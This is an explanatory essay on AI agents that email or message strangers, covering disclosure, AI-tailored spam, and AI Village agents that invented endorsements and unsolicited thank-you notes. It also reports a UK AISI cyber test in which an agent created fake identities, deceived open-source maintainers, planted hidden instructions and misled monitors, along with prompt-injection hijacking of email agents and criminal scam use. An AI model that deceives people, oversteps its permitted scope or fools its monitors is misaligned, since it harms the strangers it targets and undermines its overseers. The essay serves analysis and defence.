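Finally, an agent can use its own user's identity. If it writes from the user's mailbox, the name, account and supporting evidence are all real, and it can copy the user's style from old emails. The message also draws on the user's relationship with the recipient. A sister who reads "Can you lend me £200 until Friday?" thinks of earlier loans and shared jokes, and doesn't check the domain. If a fraudster has hijacked the agent, the request itself is almost the only false thing she could notice.

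Usually the agent has not been hijacked and the user wants the message sent. The recipient may be wrong only about whether a person or an AI wrote it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on disclosing AI involvement for 21 of the 30 agents they reviewed. Their summary states that most agents don't disclose it by default, which public documents alone can't establish. They invited the companies to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who sets up the agent, so whether a third party is told depends on a firm that may never have thought about it.

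Some agents identify themselves to websites. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, and seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website can check. Six others imitate an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The signature and identifiers reach a website's server, not the people who use the site. If an agent types an enquiry into a plumber's contact form, the plumber sees only the enquiry unless the website passes on the agent's identification.

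Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for users, and so need not follow rules written for automated crawlers. Amazon evidently disagreed, and threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. The same comparison could support disclosure in messages, since a human assistant who writes to a stranger usually signs their own name and says whom they work for.

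### Whether an approved message needs a label

It is easier to argue for disclosing AI involvement when an agent writes to strangers unsupervised than when the user has read and approved the exact text and sent it from their own account.

People have long signed letters drafted by secretaries, and politicians deliver speeches written by others. A signature means that the signer stands behind the words, and a user who approves an email does the same. A rule requiring emails to disclose AI use would also have to define which uses count. If it covered every email that a model had corrected, translated or shortened, labels would be so common that readers would stop noticing them. The rule could also embarrass people who use a model because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language, and recipients might take their emails less seriously. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, and recipients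 who had learned to expect labels might assume that an honest person wrote an unlabelled phishing email.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that the recipient can't see how carefully the user read the text. A user who approves an email out of habit has given it less attention than an employer who reads and signs a letter written by a secretary. Recipients also use the effort in a message to decide how much to put into their reply. Someone may spend an evening answering a long, thoughtful request, but might not if they knew it had taken the sender one click. Apologies and letters of condolence matter largely because of the effort the sender put into them.

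Even when a user approves a message before the agent sends it, the agent may read the reply. If it does, a friend who writes back with news of an illness is sharing it with the agent and the company that runs it, as well as with the user. If the agent also answers without asking again, it is sending messages the user has not approved.

Labels identifying AI senders would probably do less to prevent manipulation than their supporters hope. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, participants gave personal details to chatbots that asked for them, even though they knew the chatbots were machines. A label also doesn't make an unwanted message welcome, as Rob Pike's response to an AI's thank-you note showed. But the label did let Pike know at once that the note came from an AI, so he didn't have to write a polite reply.

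These arguments favour requiring disclosure only when the agent will read or answer the replies, rather than labelling every text a model has touched. The recipient then has a practical reason to know, and a sentence in the first message would be enough. A plumber who receives a single enquiry about the price of a kitchen tap, which the user has approved, loses little by not knowing who drafted it. This rule would also be easier to apply, since a company can tell whether its agent has access to the inbox but not how much of a text is the user's own.

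A user who rejects even that could still accept that an agent must not deny being an AI when somebody sincerely asks. Asking shows that the answer matters to that person, and a truthful reply doesn't require labels on emails to anyone else. OpenAI's rules for Operator already forbade users from misleading people about whether they were dealing with an AI. Training alone didn't ensure honesty about this in the models that Gressel and colleagues tested, which never admitted to being AI when instructed to pose as human.

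## Unsolicited messages sent in bulk

Spam can do harm without any fraud, and whether or not it breaks anti-spam law. It takes a little attention from everyone who gets it, and most of them want nothing from the sender. Senders can ignore this harm because it falls on other people. Easy tailoring makes it worse, because people can delete an obvious mass mailing at a glance but have to read an email that seems meant for them. A label saying that an AI wrote the email usually comes too late, because people have already opened the email when they see it.

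### What a personal touch costs each side

Suppose a sender emails 10,000 strangers. The system that Czybik and colleagues built produced a tailored email for about three cents, while a hand-written one cost $4.03 in labour at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. The table values the recipients' time at the same wage. The calculation is based on the assumptions that people need three seconds to delete an obvious mass mailing and 30 seconds to read an email that seems meant for them, and that a generic email costs a tenth of a cent.

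| 10,000 emails | Sender's cost | Recipients' time | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $10 | 8 hours | $290 |
| Tailored by hand | $40,300 | 83 hours | $2,880 |
| Tailored by models | $300 | 83 hours | $2,880 |

Someone who tailors emails by hand spends 14 times as much as the recipients lose, so they have good reason to write only to people who might be interested. When an AI model tailors the emails, the recipients lose almost ten times what the sender spends. With generic spam, recipients lose even more for each dollar the sender spends, but it wastes only a tenth as much of their time because they can recognize it without reading it.

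The result doesn't depend much on the 30-second figure. At this wage, three cents pays for about three seconds, so almost any email that gets read costs the recipient more than the sender. The introduction to the paper by Czybik and colleagues also mentions a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each, which would raise the break-even point to just under five seconds. A polite reply that takes five minutes costs the recipient $2.88, enough to send almost 100 more emails.

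### AkiraBot's 420,000 websites

*AkiraBot*, an investigation by the security firm SentinelOne, describes a spam program that used a model to make its sales messages look personal. The program filled in contact forms and live chat boxes on the websites of small and medium-sized businesses, offering to raise their search ranking. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* reports that the service cost about $30 a month and calls it a scam.

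AkiraBot copied text from each website and passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the outline of a sales message. The model returned a message that named and briefly described the business. The wording was different every time, so filters couldn't rely on finding repeated text. SentinelOne considered the web addresses in the messages the easiest part to block, although the operator kept changing those too.

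The program's logs go back to September 2024 and list more than 420,000 different sites as targets. The January 2025 files alone record about 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures, so nearly nine in ten of those attempts succeeded. 404 Media reports the 80,000 successes alongside the 420,000 targets, which makes the success rate look like about one in five, but the two figures cover different periods. Success means only that the program logged the message as submitted. The logs don't record whether anyone read it or paid for the service.

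The operator didn't need many customers, because at three cents a message, 1,000 messages would cost $30, which one new subscriber would cover in the first month. AkiraBot's real costs were probably different, since it did less research on each target than the German system, but its operator paid for services that helped it get past websites' bot defences.

AkiraBot is a conventional program that uses a model for one step, and its operator chose the list of targets. A sales agent could also pick the businesses and answer the owners who wrote back. Honest companies have the same incentive to use such an agent, because the calculation above is the same for a good product. OpenAI disabled the key that gave AkiraBot access to its model and said that its policies forbid using the model's output for spam. A provider cannot cut off a spammer who runs a small model on their own hardware, as the German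 researchers did.

### How much spam AI writes

AI wrote 51% of spam in April 2025, according to the best available estimate. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda produced it by analysing unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 onwards. They attributed only 14% of business email compromise in April 2025 to AI. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, explains in an article on SmarterMSP that the team assumed people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any of those emails that a detector flagged as AI-generated counted as a false alarm, which let the team measure how often the detector mistook human writing for AI.

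Attackers may have less use for AI in fraud that targets a few chosen people, often a senior person who can approve a payment. Spammers gain more from rewording a message many times. Some of the spam that the detectors flagged consisted of variants of one message, and Hao thinks the senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks. The AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the human ones, but were about equally urgent. Hao concludes that attackers mostly use AI to polish their emails, and possibly their English, without changing their tactics.

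This means that the 51% probably includes many emails that people planned themselves and used a model only to tidy up. The figure also doesn't measure volume. If spammers merely replaced their old templates with AI text, nobody would receive more spam than before. The figure doesn't show how many of the emails an agent sent either, because a detector analyzes only the text. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, said the result was not "something to panic over—yet" (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

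The estimate is now 20 months old, and the true share has probably risen. Barracuda (2026) noted that MIT Technology Review was still using the estimate in February 2026. Better grammar hasn't necessarily made campaigns better. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), a December post by the email security company, describes AI-assisted campaigns as much sloppier than the hype suggests.

### From global poverty to 300 emails

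Agents in AI Village started sending unsolicited email on their own. In the autumn of 2025, the organisers gave the agents the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the four Claude agents then set out to promote it by emailing charities. For a later goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Both campaigns were effectively sales outreach, in which the agents promoted a product they had made to strangers.

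Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post on the project's own site, counts about 300 emails that AI agents tried to send in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Most of the 300 emails contained false statements.

Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two of the agents, and both clearly turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless took the polite refusal as a sign that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".

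The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote to another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, though another AI agent had done so. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1, which had itself received one of the two refusals, eventually told people that Heifer was "deploying globally". The notes that the software supplied to Opus at every step contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning and leaves open whether to call the statements lies.

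Sonnet's misreading can't fully explain the false claims, because they also appeared in the puzzle game emails, where no agent had passed on a false endorsement. Most of the agents began accurately but started to make things up after about five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers.

Other models behaved differently, but there is much less evidence about them. GPT-5 sent only seven emails and also made up endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful ones. The difference could come from the models or from the small number of emails, since the Claude agents began to go wrong at about seven emails.

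The false statements did limited damage because so few emails arrived. As agents get better at finding addresses, more of their emails will arrive, and more people will have to read them.

### The Christmas emails

The agent that thanked Rob Pike on Christmas Day did have a real address. It had been asked to do random acts of kindness and responded by listing famous programmers, starting with Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft. After Pike, it was considering others, including Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

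Willison found in the logs that the agent composed the email to Pike over several short sessions. One ended after it entered the address, another after it typed the subject line and a third after it wrote the text. Each time, it left itself a note only about what remained to be done, then resumed in a new session. A person who had to return to an email three times would have had three chances to reconsider sending it.

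Another agent, GPT-5.2, emailed its thanks to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and put "no reply needed" in the subject line. That was considerate and would have saved the staff from writing a reply, which takes the most time, but they still had to read the email.

Pike wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. He objected mainly to the money and natural resources that companies spend on AI, and to being thanked for simpler software by a product of that spending, rather than to losing time. Willison sympathised, arguing that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. He compared Pike's reaction to the backlash against a Google advertisement in which the company's AI helps a child write to their hero. The child did admire the hero, though, while the note to Pike expressed gratitude that nobody at AI Village had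 felt that morning.

### Who should decide to write to a stranger

After the complaints, the organisers added an instruction telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and also messaged them to say so. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, reported that the agents were complying so far. He conceded that the rule should probably have come earlier, when the agents began writing to charities.

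Willison thinks the decision to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". Binksmith argues that the agents need email accounts because the project studies how well they do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which require contacting people. He also expected the time lost to be "pretty minimal". In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking also quotes him as saying it is "valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Hawking was unimpressed, and pointed out that the agents had raised only $1,984 for charity by late September.

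Binksmith says people reacted more negatively than the team had predicted, and he is right that a closed test would have missed this. But his examples justify much less than what the agents did. An agent organising an event has to write to venues, which want enquiries, whereas Pike had offered nothing for sale and had no connection with the project. Even the German phishing researchers, who set out to deceive people, worked with the university's administration, security team and data protection office, and wrote only to its staff. AI Village could have recruited volunteers willing to hear from agents at unpredictable times, or had a person approve each first message to a stranger.

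Requiring approval would also make tailored emails more expensive to send. If a person earning the average American wage spent one minute checking each one, it would cost the sender 61 cents, about twice the value of the 30 seconds that the recipient was assumed to spend reading it. Willison argues for his rule on moral grounds, but it would also restore much of the restraint that cheap tailoring removed, because writing to a stranger would again cost the sender more than the recipient.

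His rule need not forbid an agent from asking three plumbers for quotes on a householder's behalf, because the householder has decided to contact strangers and has a real job to offer. Nobody at AI Village had decided to contact Pike.

### When the assistant writes unasked

An AI assistant can send unwanted email even when nobody has given it a campaign or a vague goal. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct, an AI assistant still in private testing, had sent an email from her account without checking with her. *Incident 1674* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that the email was harmless, but that she lost trust in the assistant and disconnected it from her email. Spear Street Technology, which runs Instinct, said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

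Other accounts make the case sound bigger. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, refers to "emails" in the plural and says the assistant kept accessing inboxes after users revoked its access. The AI Incident Database gives a narrower account of the access problem, in which the assistant used email data it had kept, and nobody has confirmed that it still had access to the account.

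The single harmless email sent in Stanton's name was not spam, and Stanton was the first person it wronged. But more people are giving assistants the ability to send email in their names. Since August 2026, Claude has been able to send, answer and forward Gmail messages without asking each time, if the user allows it, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). The OECD's monitor had identified no incidents with the new feature at the time.

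If a million people had such an assistant and each assistant sent one needless email a week, recipients would spend more than 8,000 hours a week reading these emails, at 30 seconds each. A limit on the number of emails per account would not prevent this, because no account would be sending in bulk.

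## Deceptive messages the user never asked for

The email that an assistant sent from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account without asking was harmless. An agent can also send fraudulent emails that its user never asked for, in two ways. The agent may deceive people to reach the goal its user set, or an outsider may plant instructions in something the agent reads and make it deceive the user's contacts. The best-documented example of an agent choosing deception comes from a British government laboratory.

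### The test runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. The agent's task was to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

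AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent rather than separate attacks.

That agent first attacked the test network, as instructed, and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent searched GitHub for a project from which the machine might download software and picked one whose developers had no connection with the test. Malicious code hidden in that project might have reached the machine. This method is called a supply-chain attack.

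The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project's code. The proposal looked like a bug fix but contained a hidden program for installing malware. The change would take effect only if a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, accepted it.

During UK safety tests, an AI agent researched a project's two maintainers and emailed both under invented names. It also sent five file transfers. Some of its messages carried harmful files, while others only tried to persuade. The agent switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. It also planted hidden instructions where the project's AI coding assistants might read them, and left a false automated notice that a change had been approved.

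A member of the public who distrusted the code ran it in a sealed environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When a GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then replaced the hidden program with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, then thanked the reviewer from the first account. Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, in which the agent planned to post the review a few minutes after its denial so that the two would not look coordinated.

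A human maintainer refused the code. The sequence had taken 34.5 hours. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. The team was monitoring the network generally, and nobody was watching the exercise itself. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

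Agents in separate runs also began to help each other. One left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had made. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts. The Record reports that the agents also shared login details.

### What pushed the agent towards deception

AISI had asked the agent to break into AISI's own simulated network, but had not asked it to deceive anyone. AISI says the agent kept looking for ways to reach the flag, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. This describes what happened but doesn't explain why this agent deceived people when most agents did not.

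The most obvious explanations are open internet access and disabled filters. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Without the internet, no stranger could have received a message. But AISI set up all 122 runs this way, and the results varied by model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models never did in their combined 44 runs, perhaps because they were better behaved or because they lacked the skill to get that far.

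The missing filters might have stopped this attack. Anthropic later examined other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters screen for hacking, so they might let through an email that only lies about who has reviewed a document.

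The task was also harder than AISI intended, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not reach the flag without breaking the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. Anthropic has since built an exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. All three models faced the same task, so the task can't explain the difference.

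Nobody had told the agents not to contact strangers. AISI's technical report lists this among five possible factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI says it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's follow-up study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment that gives some idea of the effect a ban would have had.

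A long-running agent can process only so much text at once, so its software regularly replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, then let Mythos 5 continue from it in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

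A ban would therefore probably have prevented most of this behaviour. But with only 25 trials, the true rate of disobedience could be from 4% to 30%, and even 4% is high for an agent that can write to strangers. The ban appeared in the summary, and agents might obey it more often if it were in the user's own instructions.

The last explanation, suggested by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman in a quote published by The Decoder, is that models learn separate habits for different kinds of task. A hacking exercise may resemble training tasks that rewarded only completion, so the model tries to complete it without the caution it learned in other settings. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a related explanation, that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic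 trained the model.

Anthropic does have that information, and it found no single cause. Its training records contained examples of biased reasoning. If training had rewarded that reasoning, the examples should have become more frequent over time, but they didn't. Adding more training on good behaviour did reduce the bias. Schulman's explanation is plausible and would account for the differences between models, but nobody has confirmed it.

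### Whether the agent took the maintainers for real people

AISI's most important caveat in August was that it could not tell when the agent "understood it was taking real world action", and the evidence was mixed. This matters because lying to a fictional character in an exercise harms nobody. If the agent had good reason to think the maintainers were fictional, it was mistaken about the facts, and clearer information should have stopped it. AISI also warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

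The 16 added pieces of information did not stop the model, and its reasons for calling the maintainers simulated were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of cases, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it was 2026. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

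The summaries in the original run probably made matters worse, because they called real people things like "persona", and each new stretch of work then began from a text that treated those people as fictional. Something similar happened in AI Village, where one agent's claim that a charity had "validated" a tool went into the notes that other agents worked from. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the misleading words with neutral ones before their experiments, but Mythos 5 still attacked.

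When the summary included about four of the added pieces of information, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked when the researchers let it continue the task from the same summary. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

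Looking for a single belief behind the agent's messages may therefore be a mistake. In July, Anthropic explained three of its own incidents by saying that its models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. In September it corrected itself, writing that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

An agent's bad reasoning can also mislead whoever checks its work. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward, and found that they would have missed an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model's argument that its environment was simulated convinced the monitors too.

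### The same temptation for eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a larger test to see whether the July attack was specific to one model. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had already failed and attacking uninvolved outsiders, who were also simulated, looked like a way forward. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to these outsiders, and the main explanation found in its reasoning when it did not.

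| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
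| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, but mainly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties (last column), so it might deliver something where the attack is easier. One Mythos 5 run stopped short after the model failed to get an email account or a GitHub account. A model that stops for such reasons becomes more dangerous as it gets better at overcoming these difficulties.

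Deceiving people was a step toward delivery, and some models did it without reaching delivery. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and tried to influence a human reviewer in 6%. Its true rates may be higher, because it used up its context window before the test ended in 153 of the 200 runs.

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it still broke the limits it had been given. It might act differently when the results are real.

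Attack rates also depend on how the test is designed. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1% of runs in this test, compared with about 30% in Anthropic's exercise with no permitted solution. When Järviniemi and colleagues started ten models in the middle of the July attack, the models continued it in 42% of trials, although that figure includes trials in which they only prepared a further attack. These rates are useful for comparing models within one test, but they don't predict how often an office assistant will invent a reviewer.

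### What the companies replied

Anthropic's account of the incident changed over three months. It first said, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incident to a failure of operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By October, Constantin reports, the company was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". "Alignment" here means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given.

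OpenAI, whose model accounted for two of the 19 actions, told Scientific American that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is true, and AISI said so itself. Anthropic argues in its September assessment that such behaviour is unlikely where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested only hacking challenges and make no claim about other work. When the task is to break in, deceiving a gatekeeper may well look like part of the job. But the AI Village agents that invented endorsements for a benefits tool had no hacking task, so milder deception can occur without one.

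The July incident was also worse in one respect than those Anthropic had found in its own tests. Agents in AISI's runs hid evidence and worked with other agents, while Anthropic saw no attempt to do either in the incidents it found.

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. By the time of the follow-up study, AISI was giving METR the transcripts, but the review was still to come. Until it appears, the detailed analyses come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that made the model. Their analyses agree on the main points, but the two organisations worked closely together and shared their findings.

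### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, outside any test, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up their own agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Anthropic treats the case as a real-world warning sign.

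Anthropic calls the agent autonomous. The Decoder writes that a human was "at least partly behind that one", but does not explain what the human did, which determines what kind of case this is. If the human ordered an attack on a named person, they misused the agent. If they gave it a combative character and left it running, they share responsibility for the attack even though they didn't ask for it. The case would be a clear example of an agent choosing coercion by itself only if the human did neither.

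The July incident is therefore better evidence that an agent can take up such methods unprompted, because AISI had a record of the instructions, actions and reasoning, while the February case is better evidence that the problem can reach people outside a laboratory. In both, an agent tried to influence a maintainer who stood in the way of its goal. The July agent invented colleagues who approved of its code, whereas the February agent attacked Shambaugh in public. Advice on spotting phishing would not have helped Shambaugh, because an open attack can frighten or humiliate its target without misleading them about who sent it.

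### When an outsider hijacks the agent

Prompt injection can make an agent send a fraudulent email that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Suppose an accountant called Anna has an agent that can read her mail and send messages. An outsider sends her an email containing an instruction meant for the agent. Anna then asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the agent looks up her clients and writes to them, perhaps with new bank details for an invoice.

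The outsider has not stolen a password or broken into anything, yet the emails are as credible as any others from Anna's real account. A careful client who replies to ask whether the new details are right may get an answer from the same agent. Anna may not find out until someone phones her.

This can happen with any agent that can read text written by outsiders and send messages. Almost any useful email assistant can do both. The instruction can arrive in an email, but it can also be on a supplier's website or in a shared document that the agent opens.

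The July incident included attempts at this kind of hijacking, with an AI agent as the outsider. The hidden instructions on GitHub were meant to make other people's coding assistants run malicious code. AISI describes its agents' most serious attempts as unsuccessful. The notes that agents left for each other worked better. Those agents all had the same kind of task and following the notes helped them with it, so they weren't hijacked in the usual sense. But they did act on text that an unknown writer had left on a public website, and hijacking depends on agents doing that.

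Much ordinary email consists of instructions, so Anna's agent can't protect her by ignoring them all. A client asks her to send a form to his wife, and a colleague asks her to tell the team that a meeting has moved. Anna may have an agent precisely to handle such requests. The agent has to judge whether she would want each one carried out, and an outsider can word an instruction so that it seems she would.

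Trusting only known senders doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider may already control a known sender's agent. A model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish a task may also accept a planted instruction more readily if following it looks like progress. The findings on motivated reasoning suggest this risk, but nobody in the July investigation tested it.

In tests, agents have resisted planted instructions only some of the time. Before OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it tried the agent on 31 scenarios containing such instructions. The model fell for them 62% of the time without protection, 47% when it was told to be careful, and 23% with all of OpenAI's measures for the model in place. The warning alone therefore helped much less than the full set of measures. Operator is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would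 fail.

Even a low failure rate is a problem, because an outsider can try many times. Suppose a test that tries each scenario once finds that planted instructions work 1% of the time. If attempts are independent, an outsider who sends 100 different versions to one agent has a 63% chance that at least one will work, and one who sends a single version to 10,000 agents can expect to take over 100 of them.

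Hijacked accounts could also hijack others. If the email that Anna's agent sends to her contacts contains the same planted instruction, the agents of some recipients may follow it and write to their own contacts in turn. The attack grows as long as each hijacked account leads to more than one other:

people written to × share whose agents read the email × share of those agents that obey > 1

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each account writes to 200 people and that 10% of them have an agent that reads and sends mail. The attack spreads if more than 5% of those agents obey the email. If half of the 200 people have such an agent, the attack spreads if more than 1% obey. A failure rate that is tolerable while few people use email agents could therefore become dangerous once many do. The spread would slow as more of the emails went to people who had already received one, or if mail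 providers noticed the attack.

People who receive such emails can't tell whether the agent was hijacked or chose the deception itself. To find out, an investigator needs a record of what the model read before it wrote the email. If the record contains an outsider's instruction, the investigator can look for whoever planted it. No outsider was involved if the record contains only the user's request and the agent's own reasoning, as in the worst of the July runs.

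## How far real fraudsters rely on agents

Nobody had told the agents in the British test to deceive strangers, but criminals use AI for that purpose, and they can give it a little of the work or nearly all of it. A criminal can ask a chatbot for text and send it by hand. Software can automate part of the exchange, for instance by answering everyone who clicks on an advertisement. An agent can also run the campaign, from choosing the victims to answering them, while its user does little more than set the goal. AI companies have published many cases of criminals getting help from a chatbot, a few of partial automation and hardly any of fraud run by an agent.

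### Scam workers with a chatbot

The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026 used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, but its workers apparently sent them themselves. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and placed the network in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have often linked to scam compounds. The workers posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and used ChatGPT to make pictures of forged passports and legal notices to support these roles. Their messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses. They also used ChatGPT to keep records of employees' debts, fines and pay deductions, which suggests that the operation relied on human workers rather than agents.

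Even an elaborate deception can work this way. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes WhatsApp groups in which scammers used half a dozen accounts to pose as an expert and his investors chatting about their trades. They had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once. Other scammers pasted a target's messages into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation as the invented expert. Some asked it to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI.

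State-backed groups use chatbots in much the same way. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean groups in particular use AI to research personas suited to specific jobs. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Some asked who worked in the finance or personnel departments of large companies, which helps in targeting phishing emails.

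### When software answers first

A fake dating agency called "Klub Romantis" automated part of its conversations with targets, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Its operators, very probably in Cambodia, advertised it to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A man who followed the link met an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT handled some of the chat, and software connected directly to OpenAI's models handled the rest. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to pay for a series of "missions", ending with the largest demand, which the workers called the "kill".

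The gang had therefore automated the opening stage, where most conversations fail, and used people to handle the payments. Herley's argument about the effort wasted on failed conversations would lead us to expect this, because a bot that costs almost nothing to run can talk to any number of men who will never pay.

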